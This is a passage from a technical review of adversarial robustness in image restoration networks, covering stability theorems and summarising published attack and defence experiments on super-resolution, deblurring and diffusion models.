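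The researchers also prove that failure is almost certain for some Gaussian noise with a small mean. One can construct such noise by centring a very narrow Gaussian distribution on the damaging perturbation, which makes it closer to a slightly randomised attack than to zero-mean sensor noise. They acknowledge that this theorem does not specify the size of the variance. A further theorem allows the variance to shrink to zero as the number of measurements grows, under stricter conditions.

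In one experiment, Gaussian noise with zero mean caused the MRI network DeepMRI-net to remove a feature from a scan. In another, the network AUTOMAP produced obvious artefacts when the mean of the noise came from worst-case perturbations computed for a different image. These examples show that random noise can cause such failures, but not how often it does.

Another of their theorems shows that for any network that does well on its training images, there are infinitely many larger collections of images, each containing the training set, on which the network adds or alters detail with high probability. The proof constructs these collections to suit the network, and doesn't show that real photographs or scans form such a collection. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on training error alone, but it doesn't show that deployed networks fail often.

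### Realism and consistency

The null-space bound concerns accuracy, meaning closeness to the true image. Generative restorers aim for an image that looks real and agrees with the observation. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad proved in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2024) that this aim also conflicts with stability.

They judge a restorer by how hard it is to tell restored pairs of images from real ones. A real pair is a natural image and its degraded version, while a restored pair is the restorer's output and the degraded image it started from. They measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance W, roughly the average distance one has to move the restored pairs to make their distribution match that of the real ones. W is zero only if the outputs look completely natural and are completely consistent with the observations.

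The theorem assumes that the degradation is not invertible, so that at least some observations fit more than one possible clean image, and that the restorer is deterministic, so that it always gives the same output for the same input. Then

Lipschitz constant of f ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are positive constants that depend on the images and the degradation. Reducing W by a factor of 100 makes the first term 10 times larger. As W approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

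Suppose a blurry face could have come from many people, half of whom wear glasses. A restorer that never draws glasses produces too few of them, and one that averages the possibilities draws faint, unrealistic ones. To draw realistic glasses at the right rate, a deterministic restorer has to draw them for about half of the blurry faces that look nearly like this one. For some of those faces, a tiny change in the input must therefore make the glasses appear or disappear.

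The proof uses the fact that, for some observations y, there are two groups of possible clean images at least a distance β apart, each with positive probability. If W is small, there must be two inputs very close to y whose outputs are near different groups. The inputs are at most a multiple of √W apart, while the outputs are almost β apart, and dividing the output distance by the input distance gives the bound.

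Natural-looking outputs do not by themselves force a restorer to be unstable. Ohayon and colleagues consider a standard normal number X, observed as Y = X + N, where the noise N is also standard normal. The rule Y/√2 has exactly the right output distribution, and its Lipschitz constant is only about 0.71. But it produces each value of X from only one value of Y, whereas the same X can actually lead to many values of Y, so the pairs (output, Y) are not distributed like the pairs (X, Y). When the researchers trained a deterministic network to match the distribution of pairs, its output zigzagged as Y increased.

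This theorem is also an impossibility result. Nobody knows m₁ and m₂ for photographs, so it can't be used to calculate a number for a deployed model. The Lipschitz constant can also be large because the output changes sharply in just one region, which could in principle contain only inputs that rarely occur.

To see whether the trade-off holds in practice, Ohayon and colleagues attacked 14 super-resolution networks on 100 test images, changing each pixel by at most one grey level. They computed the average ratio of output change to input change, and used features from an image-recognition network to estimate the mismatch between pairs. Networks with a smaller mismatch tended to have a higher ratio, which fits other tests where GAN-trained models were more fragile. The main plots leave out networks that are far from the trade-off, which makes the pattern look cleaner, but the appendix includes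 them all. The average over many images is better evidence of fragility than the theorem, because it can't be explained by a single point where the output changes steeply.

### The face experiments

An attacked output that still looks natural may be a reasonable guess at the original, but the attack matters if someone makes a decision based on the image. Ohayon and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, which they shrank to 32×32 pixels before adding mild Gaussian noise. GFPGAN, a deterministic network that produces realistic faces, enlarged them to 512×512.

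The attacker could change each input pixel by up to 16 grey levels and took 100 gradient steps, computing gradients through both GFPGAN and a gender classifier to make the classifier output "female". The researchers then used a different classifier to judge the results.

| Images | Classified as "female" |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 61.2% |
| GFPGAN outputs, no attack | 63.3% |
| GFPGAN outputs, attacked | 72.2% |
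| RRDB outputs, no attack | 59.1% |
| RRDB outputs, attacked | 56.9% |

Some attacked GFPGAN outputs had new make-up or jewellery, although the inputs looked almost unchanged. The attack raised the number of faces labelled "female" by a net 89 out of 1,000, or about a quarter of the 367 that the classifier had not already labelled that way. This is a moderate success for a budget twice the usual 8/255. The attack probably looks weaker than it would have against the first classifier, because it had to fool a second one.

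The researchers trained the other network, RRDB, on the same data, but only to match pixel values, so its faces are blurrier. The attack failed on RRDB, and the share of its faces labelled "female" even fell slightly. A similar attack aimed at making faces look older also affected GFPGAN more. These results fit the theorem, but the two networks differ in design as well as in training, so realism may not explain the whole difference. The experiment does show that GFPGAN, a widely available model, is fragile under this attack.

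### What a random sampler escapes

The theorem does not apply to a restorer that uses fresh random numbers on each run, because it can give different outputs for the same input. For each of those blurry faces, it can produce glasses on half of its runs, so it doesn't have to switch from glasses to no glasses between neighbouring inputs. A restorer that samples each possible clean image with its correct probability given y is called a posterior sampler. Ohayon and others showed earlier that only a posterior sampler can be both perfectly natural and perfectly consistent.

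In the one-number example, the sampler returns Y/2 plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. It matches the pairs exactly, and if the noise stays the same, changing Y by 1 changes the output by only 0.5.

More generally, the probabilities can change smoothly even if the most likely image changes abruptly. *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl, 2023) uses an existing result that the distribution of possible clean images moves by at most a constant times the change in y. The result covers ordinary Gaussian noise, among other cases, but the constant can be very large if the noise is weak.

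A trained sampler only approximates the correct distribution. Altekrüger and colleagues prove that if its average error over all observations is at most ε, its error at one particular observation is at most a constant times ε^(1/(n+1)), where n is the number of measurements. For a 32×32 greyscale input, n is 1,024, and reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 lowers ε^(1/(n+1)) by less than half a percent. The constant also depends on how sharply the trained network's output changes with its input, and it is larger for unlikely observations, which an attack may well produce. So the theorem shows that a sufficiently well-trained sampler would be stable, but gives little reassurance about a deployed diffusion model.

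Random sampling doesn't remove the ambiguity in the data either. If a scan fits both a healthy brain and one with a lesion, the sampler will sometimes draw the wrong one even without an attack. Drawing several samples can reveal this ambiguity, which a single deterministic output would not show.

### Unfolding networks under attack

Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, asks whether an unfolding network that withstands attacks on its training images will withstand them equally well on new ones. The network is ADMM-DAD, a compressive-sensing model whose L layers share one learned transform. This transform turns an image of n pixels into N numbers, where N is larger than n, and the network is designed to make most of these numbers close to zero.

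The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. In Kouni's version the step has length ε and changes the measurements. The developer uses this attack during training as well as testing. Kouni then bounds the gap between the average squared error on the s attacked training images and the expected squared error on attacked new images. With high probability, this gap grows no faster than

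√( N · L · log(1 + ε) / s )

Quadrupling the number of training images halves the bound, and a stronger attack raises it only slowly. The proof bounds how much the attacked output can change when the learned transform changes. This sensitivity may grow exponentially with the number of layers L, but only its logarithm enters the bound, so L appears under the square root. The proof also assumes that images and outputs have limited size and that the gradient used for the attack never gets too close to zero.

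The gap between a network's training and test errors can be small even when both errors are large. Kouni's own tests on CIFAR-10 included a second unfolding network, ISTA-Net. When ε rose from 0.01 to 1, its gap fell from 0.0070 to 0.0015, but its error on attacked test images rose from 0.023 to 0.229.

ADMM-DAD did much better, with an attacked test error of 0.020 at ε = 0.01 and 0.034 at ε = 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee these errors, which were measured for one type of attack, and it doesn't limit how far an attack can move the output for a particular image. It therefore doesn't show whether a deployed unfolding network is fragile or safe.

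The bound is probably far from tight. The full version contains the factor √(Nn/s), which is about 14 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, while the measured gaps for ADMM-DAD were between 0.00002 and 0.00012. Kouni lists tightness and an extension of the theory to PGD as open questions. In the experiments, the gaps under a 10-step PGD attack grew in much the same way as under FGSM. The theory also doesn't explain why a larger transform reduced the errors both with and without an attack, since the bound gets worse as N increases.

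## Attack experiments on super-resolution

In 2018, Yin and colleagues used super-resolution to mislead other programs that read the enlarged image. In 2019, Choi and colleagues tested how badly a small perturbation could spoil the enlarged image itself. Later studies have mostly applied their method to newer networks.

### The 2019 experiments

Choi and colleagues attacked eight networks and, for comparison, bicubic interpolation, which needs no training. They used the versions of the networks that the developers had released. Every method enlarged images fourfold in each direction. The test images came from three standard collections, Set5, Set14 and BSD100.

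| Network | Weights (millions) | Convolutional layers | GAN training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 43.1 | 69 | no |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 37 | no |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 815 | no |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 95 | yes |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 351 | yes |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 351 | no |
| CARN | 1.1 | 34 | no |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 43 | no |

The attack was the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), a close relative of PGD. It took 50 steps, each one-fiftieth of the perturbation budget, which ranged from 1/255 to 32/255.

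For EDSR on Set5 with a budget of 8/255, the PSNR between the original and altered inputs was 41.37 dB. Between the two outputs it was only 17.05 dB. Inverting the PSNR formula gives the root-mean-square change in grey levels:

input: 255 / 10^(41.37/20) ≈ 2.2

output: 255 / 10^(17.05/20) ≈ 36

EDSR therefore magnified the perturbation about 16 times. This figure is approximate because the PSNR values are averages over five images. The altered inputs looked almost the same as the originals, but most networks produced outputs covered with patterns resembling fingerprints. ESRGAN produced the worst images, with damage across the whole image.

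The attack changed the input by only 2.2 grey levels out of a permitted 8, about a quarter of its budget. With such small steps, a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all 50 steps. Huang and colleagues later compared this step rule with one that starts with large steps and shrinks them. On a newer network, with eightfold enlargement and the same budget, the output PSNR was 22.87 dB with the old rule and 17.07 dB with the new one. The 2019 figures may therefore understate the damage a better attack could have done.

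### Training aim, size and design

ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, but only ESRGAN's training included a GAN, so the training must explain why ESRGAN was clearly more fragile. Choi and colleagues suggest that networks trained to produce sharp textures also sharpen the perturbation. This fits the perception-robustness theorem, although the experiment came first. In their 2021 comparison, Choi and colleagues saw the same difference between SRGAN and SRResNet, which also share a structure.

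In newer experiments, Dai and Jiang attacked four networks that use a reference photo, testing two versions of each on three datasets. One version was trained only to match pixel values. The other was also trained for realism, with a GAN and a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features that a recognition network extracts. The version trained for realism lost more PSNR in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved SSMTF, a network built on the Mamba architecture. It lost more SSIM in all 12.

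This effect varied a lot between networks. On the CUFED5 dataset, training for realism raised the MASA network's loss from 2.80 to 4.96 dB, but DATSR's only from 10.14 to 10.64 dB. Network design made a bigger difference here than training. Dai and Jiang point out that MASA shrinks the reference photo before matching it to the small image, which filters out fine perturbations, whereas DATSR works at full resolution. This plausibly explains the difference, but they didn't test it by changing only this feature.

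The 2019 study also found that larger and deeper networks tended to be more fragile. This result is harder to interpret, because the eight networks differ in design and two of them used GANs. The best comparison is between EDSR and its smaller version, EDSR-baseline, which was more robust, but these two differ in both depth and number of weights. A larger network may also recover more fine detail, so the fragility could come from restoring that detail rather than from size itself.

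Choi and colleagues perturbed only a central rectangle covering a quarter of the image and measured how much damage spread beyond it. ESRGAN's output outside the rectangle fell below 30 dB in every test except the one with the smallest budget on Set5. Each convolutional layer mixes neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation can travel further in a deeper network. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because ESRGAN did worse than RRDB, which has the same number of layers.

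Bicubic interpolation was much more robust than any of the networks because its weights limit how much the output can change. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of 16 nearby input pixels, and in the common version of the rule the absolute values of the weights add up to at most about 1.56. If no input pixel changes by more than 8 grey levels, no output pixel can change by more than 12.5. Bicubic enlargements are also blurrier, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using a neural network from the effect of trying to recover lost detail.

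The researchers checked their ranking with a second measure. They applied 1,024 random perturbations of at most 1/255 to each image, computed how steeply the output changed at each one, and kept the largest value. The attack did the most damage to networks and images with high values. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be specific to I-FGSM, though both methods rely on gradients.

### Universal, transferred and targeted attacks

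For the universal attack, Choi and colleagues cropped the images to a common size so that one perturbation would fit them all. With a budget of 4/255, a single perturbation produced visible patterns in RCAN's enlargements of BSD100 images. They had computed it from those same images, which makes success easier. They also added it to images from Set14, which is a better test, and their example pictures show similar damage.

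Perturbations computed on CARN and EDSR-baseline transferred best to other networks, while those from RCAN transferred worst. If this pattern holds generally, an attacker without the target network's weights should use a small, simple network as the substitute.

The 2021 study found that universal perturbations can transfer between tasks. Perturbations made for the image-translation networks damaged SRGAN about as much as those made for other super-resolution networks. These tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one.

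The 2019 study included two targeted attacks, also with a budget of 16/255. In one, the researchers tried to make the network 4PP-EUSR turn a video frame of a man with open eyes into the neighbouring frame, in which his eyes were half closed. Ten of 20 observers said that the eyes in the result were closed. The other attack made ESRGAN change a number on a score card from 87 to 89 when enlarging it, and all 20 observers read 89.

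Both targets were close to the original, since the video frames were neighbours and the two numbers differ by one digit. The experiments don't show that an attacker could turn one scene into an unrelated one. But an attacker may only need to change a single digit, and the score card shows that an attack can falsify an image without making it look ruined.

### The vulnerability index

In 2021, Choi and colleagues defined the vulnerability index as the ratio of input PSNR to output PSNR. It corrects for how much an attack changes the input, which can vary widely between attacks with the same budget. The 2019 result for EDSR on Set5 gives an index of 41.37/17.05, or about 2.4.

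Dividing decibels is an odd way to make this correction, because decibels are logarithms. Suppose one network turns an input PSNR of 40 dB into an output PSNR of 20 dB, and another turns 60 dB into 31 dB. The first has an index of 2.0 and the second 1.94, so the first appears slightly more vulnerable. But a drop of 20 dB means the first network magnified the error 10 times, while a drop of 29 dB means the second magnified it about 28 times. Subtracting the two PSNR values would have given the magnification directly.

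The index also depends on the attack. Besides I-FGSM, the researchers used the feature disruptive attack, which reduces the variation in a network's internal signals without using its output. The deblurring network DeepDeblur had an index close to 1 under this attack, no worse than under random noise, but a much higher one under I-FGSM. Testing with only the feature disruptive attack would have made DeepDeblur seem robust.

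### Coarse and fine perturbations

The 2021 study also restricted the perturbation to coarse or fine patterns. It used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and kept only the lowest or highest quarter of frequencies in both directions. Super-resolution networks were more vulnerable to fine perturbations, while DeepDeblur was more vulnerable to coarse ones.

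This fits what the networks do. A super-resolution network reconstructs texture from traces in the finest patterns of the small image and passes the coarse content through with little change. A coarse perturbation also spoiled EDSR's output, but it visibly spoiled the input too. A deblurring network has to reconstruct missing detail from blurred regions, which contain mostly coarse patterns. However, the deblurring finding comes from only one network, and the main test left out the middle frequencies.

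### Simple defences

In 2019, Choi and colleagues tried two defences for EDSR that require no retraining. One shrinks the attacked input by one pixel and resizes it to its original dimensions. At an attack budget of 8/255, this raised the output PSNR from 16.14 to 25.01 dB. The other, called geometric self-ensemble, enlarges flipped and rotated copies of the input, reverses the flips and rotations, and averages the results. It raised the PSNR to 23.47 dB.

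Resizing reduced the typical output change from about 40 grey levels to 14, which is still easy to see. The attack was also computed without this defence. An attacker who knew about the resizing could include it when computing gradients, and would probably change the output more.

The 2021 study tested more defences and measured how much they reduced output quality on unattacked images. JPEG compression of the input lowered the vulnerability index most, but it also reduced this quality most. Random resizing and reducing the number of brightness levels lowered it too. Self-ensemble preserved it best, followed by adversarial training. No defence removed the visible damage to EDSR's attacked outputs.

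Mild compression usually doesn't change the label a classifier gives a photograph, so it can defend a classifier with little loss of accuracy. It is less suited to super-resolution, because the network needs the faint detail that compression removes.

### Networks that enlarge by any factor

The networks in the 2019 study enlarge images by one fixed factor, while LIIF and its successors let the user choose any factor, including fractions. An encoder turns the small image into features, and a second network uses these features and the position of each output pixel to compute that pixel's colour.

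The 2019 attack compares two complete outputs, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the enlargement factor. It works on LIIF at small factors, but when Huang and colleagues tried it at a factor of 8 on Set14, it ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card.

Their own attack computes only part of the output. It divides the picture into one block per pixel of the small image and picks four random positions in each block. It then maximises the difference between the colours that the network returns at those positions with and without the perturbation. The number of positions is the same for every enlargement factor and equals the number of pixels in a twofold enlargement. Since the network computes every colour from the same features, a perturbation that corrupts those features damages the picture at every size.

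A second term in the objective pushes the colours of neighbouring positions apart to help the perturbation transfer to other networks. At a scale factor of 4, the term lowered the output PSNR on other networks by only 0.03 to 0.60 dB. The perturbations still transferred reasonably well. Those made for LIIF gave an output PSNR of 16.62 dB on LIIF itself and between 23.20 and 26.69 dB on four related networks.

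These are the PSNR values on BSD100 for a stated budget of 8/255, comparing attacked with unattacked images:

| Network | Input | Enlarged ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIIF | 38.36 | 17.85 | 16.62 | 17.07 | 17.75 |
| LTE | 38.49 | 18.25 | 17.14 | 18.37 | 20.42 |
| CiaoSR | 32.80 | 12.97 | 12.35 | 12.58 | 12.89 |

CiaoSR appears by far the most fragile, partly because the attack changed its inputs more. The root-mean-square change was about 5.8 grey levels for CiaoSR and 3.1 for LIIF, possibly because LIIF's code stores pixel values between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 is only 4 grey levels. With a stated budget of 16/255, LIIF's input PSNR was 32.52 dB, close to CiaoSR's, and its output PSNR at a factor of 4 was 14.63 dB. CiaoSR's output PSNR was still lower, but by 2.3 dB instead of 4.3 dB.

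The old full-output attack was slightly stronger wherever it fitted in memory. On BSD100 at a factor of 4, it reduced LIIF's output to 16.37 dB, while the new attack reduced it to 16.62 dB. The new attack's advantage is therefore that it needs less memory. Huang and colleagues don't report whether a perturbation computed with the old attack at a factor of 2 would also spoil much larger outputs, which would be an alternative that needs equally little memory.

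The damage grows quickly with the enlargement factor at first and then levels off. At a factor of 1.01, which adds about one pixel to each side of the picture, the attack already reduced LIIF's output to 27.10 dB. The output fell to 19.15 dB at a factor of 1.5 and changed little beyond a factor of 3.

Huang and colleagues also asked 60 people to compare pairs of images. For the small inputs, 44% of answers were "undecided", and the rest split almost evenly between the original and the altered image. For the enlarged outputs, 84% of answers favoured the unattacked one. The result for the inputs is better evidence that people don't notice the perturbation than the usual 30 dB rule.

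The newer designs seem no more robust than the old ones. At an upscaling factor of 4, LIIF scored 16.62 dB under attack, close to the 16.14 dB that EDSR scored on the same 100 photographs in 2019. The attacks differ in their steps and possibly in their true budgets, so the comparison shows only that the vulnerability has persisted.

### Diffusion models

The most direct evidence on diffusion-based super-resolution comes from a 2024 conference paper by Yu, Chen and colleagues, *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models*. They attacked models including LDM-SR and SR3 by perturbing the small image that guides the diffusion process.

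The noise that a diffusion model estimates at each step should average about zero over the whole image. The attack searches for a perturbation of the low-resolution input that pushes this average away from zero. That input guides every step, so the errors tend to point in the same direction and accumulate.

In LDM-SR, SR3 and a third model that fills in missing parts of pictures, the attack worked best when it targeted a step about 80% of the way towards pure noise. An error made early in the process, when the picture is still mostly noise, grows more by the end. But the noise is also easiest to estimate then, which makes the estimate harder to disturb.

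The attack, run on 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255 and 70 steps, lowered PSNR from 20.4 to 16.3 dB and SSIM from 0.56 to 0.37. AdvDM, an earlier attack that increases the error of the noise estimate without focusing on its average, only reduced PSNR to 19.5 dB. Since the unattacked score is 20.4 dB, PSNR must have been measured against the true image, so the 16.3 dB isn't directly comparable to EDSR's 16.14 dB.

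The root-mean-square error rose from about 24 to 39 grey levels. If the attack's errors are uncorrelated with those the model makes anyway, the attack contributed about √(39² − 24²), or 31 grey levels. That corresponds to a PSNR of roughly 18 dB between attacked and unattacked outputs, which suggests that these diffusion models are not much more robust than EDSR, although the images and the attack were different. The same attack on the inpainting model did more harm after 1,000 steps than after 70, so more steps could also increase the damage here.

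A model that samples at random can escape the perception-robustness theorem, but this experiment shows that randomness alone doesn't protect a trained one. Yu and colleagues suggest that this fragility might be used to prevent the abuse of diffusion models. Similarly, Huang and colleagues suggest that image sellers could perturb their low-resolution previews so that anyone who enlarges them gets a spoiled picture.

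No attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to target the output of diffusion-based super-resolution itself. The 2024 survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* describes attacks on input images mainly for image editing and similar uses. Dai and Jiang excluded diffusion models because of their randomness. Other recent work on super-resolution either tries to mislead a downstream model, as in *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* (2025), or alters the network's weights, as in *The Double-edged Sword of Data-driven Super-Resolution*.

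Two related results suggest different conclusions about the robustness of diffusion models. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the diffusion model ResShift to clean up images perturbed to fool a classifier, on the grounds that older super-resolution methods can pass the perturbation on. But those perturbations are designed to fool the classifier, not ResShift. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier-Robust Diffusion Solvers for Inverse Problems*, report that diffusion methods typically struggle when some measurements contain gross errors. Those errors are not chosen by an attacker either, and they can be much larger than a typical perturbation budget allows.

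The 2019 finding that small perturbations can badly damage the output also holds for newer networks and at least two diffusion models. It is unknown whether the finding about training for realism also holds, because nobody seems to have compared a diffusion model with a network of the same structure trained only to match pixel values.

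## Attack experiments on deblurring

In 2021, Choi and colleagues attacked only one deblurring network, DeepDeblur. Most of the later evidence comes from two papers that share some authors. In 2022, Gandikota and colleagues compared blind with non-blind networks. In 2023, Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues attacked newer blind networks in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*.

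### The 2022 experiments

Gandikota and colleagues attacked four networks, using the developers' released weights. Two are blind. MPRNet restores the picture in several stages, and DeblurGANv2 is a network whose training included a GAN. The other two receive the blur kernel. The deep Wiener network turns the blurred image into feature maps and removes the blur from them with a Wiener filter, which works much like the regularised division described earlier. Learned gradient descent is an unfolding network.

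The test images were five celebrity faces and five photographs from a Berkeley collection, which the researchers blurred with eight different kernels. Each kernel applied to the whole picture. They ran PGD for 250 steps in the untargeted attacks and 500 in the targeted ones, many more than most restoration studies use. These are the PSNR values in decibels for the faces, with a perturbation budget of 4/255:

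| Network | Receives the kernel | No attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, compared with true image | Targeted attack, compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | no | 26.81 | 11.29 | 9.77 | 26.80 |
| DeblurGANv2 | no | 27.13 | 5.65 | 10.26 | 20.57 |
| Deep Wiener | yes | 22.91 | 11.65 | 19.28 | 11.31 |
| Learned gradient descent | yes | 26.98 | 24.13 | 24.55 | 10.19 |

Under the targeted attack, MPRNet produced the attacker's chosen image about as accurately as it normally restores the true one. In the published examples, an image of a woman becomes one of a baby, and an image of an elephant becomes one of a tiger. Larger perturbation budgets hardly improved the match, which was 26.94 dB at both 8/255 and 12/255.

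MPRNet's output was so close to the target that 9.77 dB is also roughly the PSNR between the true and target faces. A network unaffected by the attack would therefore score about 10 dB against the target, close to the 10.19 dB that learned gradient descent scored.

The true and target faces differ by a root-mean-square of about 83 grey levels, and MPRNet's normal output is within about 12 of the true face. The attack therefore moved the output by at least 71 grey levels. Since it changed no input pixel by more than 4 levels, MPRNet magnified the perturbation at least 17 times.

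The untargeted attack on DeblurGANv2 did the most damage, lowering the average PSNR of its outputs to 5.65 dB. A plain mid-grey image scores at least 6.0 dB against any photograph, because no pixel can differ from it by more than half the range. The attacked outputs were therefore further from the true faces, on average, than a blank grey image.

The researchers also tried to change a small part of the picture, so that a speed-limit sign reading 30 would read 90 after restoration. This worked on both blind networks at a budget of 4/255. It clearly worked on the deep Wiener network at 12/255, and traces of the new digit appeared at smaller budgets. Learned gradient descent barely showed the change even at 12/255.

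In another test, they tried to turn a 50 into a 90 on images blurred with kernels 25, 17 and 11 pixels wide. The deep Wiener network became harder to fool as the kernel shrank, and learned gradient descent was again the hardest to attack. A wider kernel weakens more of the fine detail, so the network has to restore the digit from fainter traces, which a small perturbation can imitate. The results are example pictures, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

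### Does knowing the kernel make deblurring safer?

Gandikota and colleagues found that the blind networks were the most susceptible in all their experiments. One reason they give is that blind deblurring is more ill-posed.

The results support this most clearly for attacks that replace the whole picture. If a restorer knows the kernel and keeps its output consistent with the observation, blurring that output again must nearly reproduce the observation. A woman's face and a baby's face still differ too much after blurring for a perturbation of 4 grey levels to account for the change. Different digits on a distant sign may look almost the same once blurred, which would explain why the deep Wiener network resisted the change to a baby's face but not the change to the speed limit.

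Knowing the kernel gave much less protection against the untargeted attack, which simply degrades the image. The deep Wiener network fell to 11.65 dB on faces, almost as low as MPRNet at 11.29 dB. The gap was wider on the Berkeley photographs, with 14.15 dB for deep Wiener and 10.59 dB for MPRNet. Learned gradient descent, the other non-blind network, scored 22.08 dB there, so deep Wiener was closer to MPRNet than to learned gradient descent.

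A difference in training also weakens the comparison. The non-blind networks were trained on blurred images with added noise, while the blind networks were trained on blurred images without added noise. Earlier work on CT scans had found that such noise improves robustness, so it may explain part of the difference in the results. It can't be a sufficient defence, because the deep Wiener network was trained with noise too.

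The blind networks were also trained on images in which the blur varies from place to place, but the main test used uniform blur. The researchers also attacked both networks with blurred images from their own test sets and saw similar failures, though they show these only as examples. Ten photographs and two networks of each kind are a small basis for a general rule.

The result for learned gradient descent is the most impressive and also the least certain. As mentioned earlier, the researchers computed the perturbations on a version with 10 steps and tested them on one with 50. Ordinary gradient descent, without the learned part, shows why this matters. Take a frequency that the blur multiplies by h. After k steps of size 1, starting from a blank image, the method has multiplied the observation at that frequency by

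(1 − (1 − h²)ᵏ) / h

With 10 steps, this factor peaks at about 2.1, near h = 0.35. With 50 steps, it peaks at about 4.5, near h = 0.16, and is about 2.9 at h = 0.35. An attack computed on the 10-step version would therefore produce stripes too coarse to do the most damage to the 50-step version. The learned network won't follow this formula exactly, so nobody knows how much the published figures understate its weakness.

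The formula also suggests that the network is stable because its limited number of steps leaves the faintest detail unrestored. Gandikota and colleagues noticed some remaining blur in its outputs. However, its PSNR without an attack was close to the best of the four, so by that measure it lost little quality in exchange for stability.

In denoising, a non-blind network receives the noise level along with the image. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models* reports that non-blind denoisers are more robust than blind ones, but that their robustness is still unsatisfactory. A non-blind deblurring network has the further disadvantage of taking the blur kernel as a second input, which an attacker might also change.

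Non-blind methods seem harder to steer towards an unrelated picture. It is unclear whether they are safer in general, and the deep Wiener network is a strong counterexample for untargeted attacks.

### Restormer, Baseline and NAFNet

Some studies of image classification had found transformers, which use self-attention to combine information from different parts of their input, more robust than convolutional networks. Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether this also held for restoration by attacking Restormer, a transformer, and Baseline and NAFNet, two networks that other researchers had designed by simplifying it. Baseline replaces self-attention with a simpler way of weighting the network's internal channels. NAFNet also replaces the usual activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, with multiplication between pairs of channels.

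All three networks are blind. The experiment used the 1,111 test images from GoPro, a standard dataset that pairs realistically motion-blurred pictures with sharp versions from a high-speed camera. The networks were trained on GoPro's training images, so their fragility can't come from an unfamiliar kind of blur.

The researchers used PGD and CosPGD with a budget of about 8/255 and steps of about 2.5 grey levels. Both attacks pushed the output away from the true sharp image. These are the resulting PSNR values against that image:

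| Network | No attack | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | CosPGD, 5 steps | CosPGD, 10 steps | CosPGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.41 | 9.04 | 7.58 | 11.36 | 9.05 | 7.59 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 10.15 | 8.71 | 7.85 | 10.15 | 8.71 | 7.85 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 10.27 | 8.66 | 5.95 | 8.67 | 6.68 | 5.81 |

Self-attention didn't protect Restormer. Both Restormer and Baseline produced ringing, which is false ripples alongside edges. After 20 steps of either attack, NAFNet's outputs were worse than a blank grey image. NAFNet produced grid patterns and mixed-up colours, which became stronger with more steps.

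NAFNet had the highest PSNR on unattacked images but did worst under the 20-step attacks. With a perturbation budget of 2/255 and five steps of CosPGD, however, NAFNet scored 18.46 dB and Baseline 16.99 dB. Which network is more robust therefore depends on the size of the perturbation.

The task seems to matter more than these design differences. *Beware of Aliases* applied the same attacks to versions of Restormer and NAFNet that remove noise from smartphone photographs. After 20 steps of CosPGD, Restormer's PSNR fell from 40.02 to 25.05 dB and NAFNet's from 39.97 to 27.97 dB. Their root-mean-square errors were then about 14 and 10 grey levels, compared with about 106 and 131 for deblurring under the same attack.

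A plausible reason is that a deblurring network learns to strengthen fine patterns, while a denoiser learns to weaken them. This would follow from the frequency differences that *Beware of Aliases* reports: blurred GoPro pictures have less power than sharp ones in the upper half of the frequency range, while noisy pictures have more power there than clean ones. DeepDeblur's greater sensitivity to coarse patterns, mentioned earlier, doesn't fit this explanation well.

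### How CosPGD weights pixels

PGD adds up the errors at all pixels and follows the gradient of the total. CosPGD first multiplies each pixel's error by a weight, and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ, where wᵢ = cos( ψ(f(y + δ)ᵢ), ψ(xᵢ) )

Lᵢ is the error at pixel i. The softmax function ψ turns the pixel's red, green and blue values into three positive numbers that add up to 1. The cosine is 1 when the output and the true image give the same three numbers, and it falls as their colours diverge. Pixels that the attack has already distorted therefore count for less in the next step. In a targeted attack, the weight is 1 − wᵢ, with wᵢ computed against the target, so the pixels furthest from the target count most.

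This idea suits semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel as road, sky and so on. Once a pixel's label is wrong, making its prediction worse doesn't help the attack. In deblurring, however, increasing the error at an already spoiled pixel still lowers the PSNR. *CosPGD* acknowledges that plain PGD can do equally well in untargeted attacks on networks that predict numerical values.

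The formula also limits the effect on photographs. Softmax removes any brightness that the three colour channels share, so black and white both become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A pixel that an attack turns from black to white therefore keeps its full weight of 1. If the colour values stay between 0 and 1, even a change from yellow to blue only lowers the weight to about 0.67.

This may be why CosPGD and PGD never differed by more than 0.05 dB on Restormer or Baseline. NAFNet's errors include false colours, which do change the weights. CosPGD beat PGD on NAFNet by 1.60 dB after 5 steps and 1.98 dB after 10, but by only 0.14 dB after 20.

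CosPGD can also be the weaker attack. On an adversarially trained NAFNet, five steps of PGD lowered the output to 15.76 dB, while CosPGD lowered it only to 17.33 dB. In *Beware of Aliases*, PGD was stronger by 2.85 dB after 10 steps on a version of Restormer with an anti-aliasing design. It is therefore sensible to run both attacks and report the lower result.

### What adversarial training restored and what it cost

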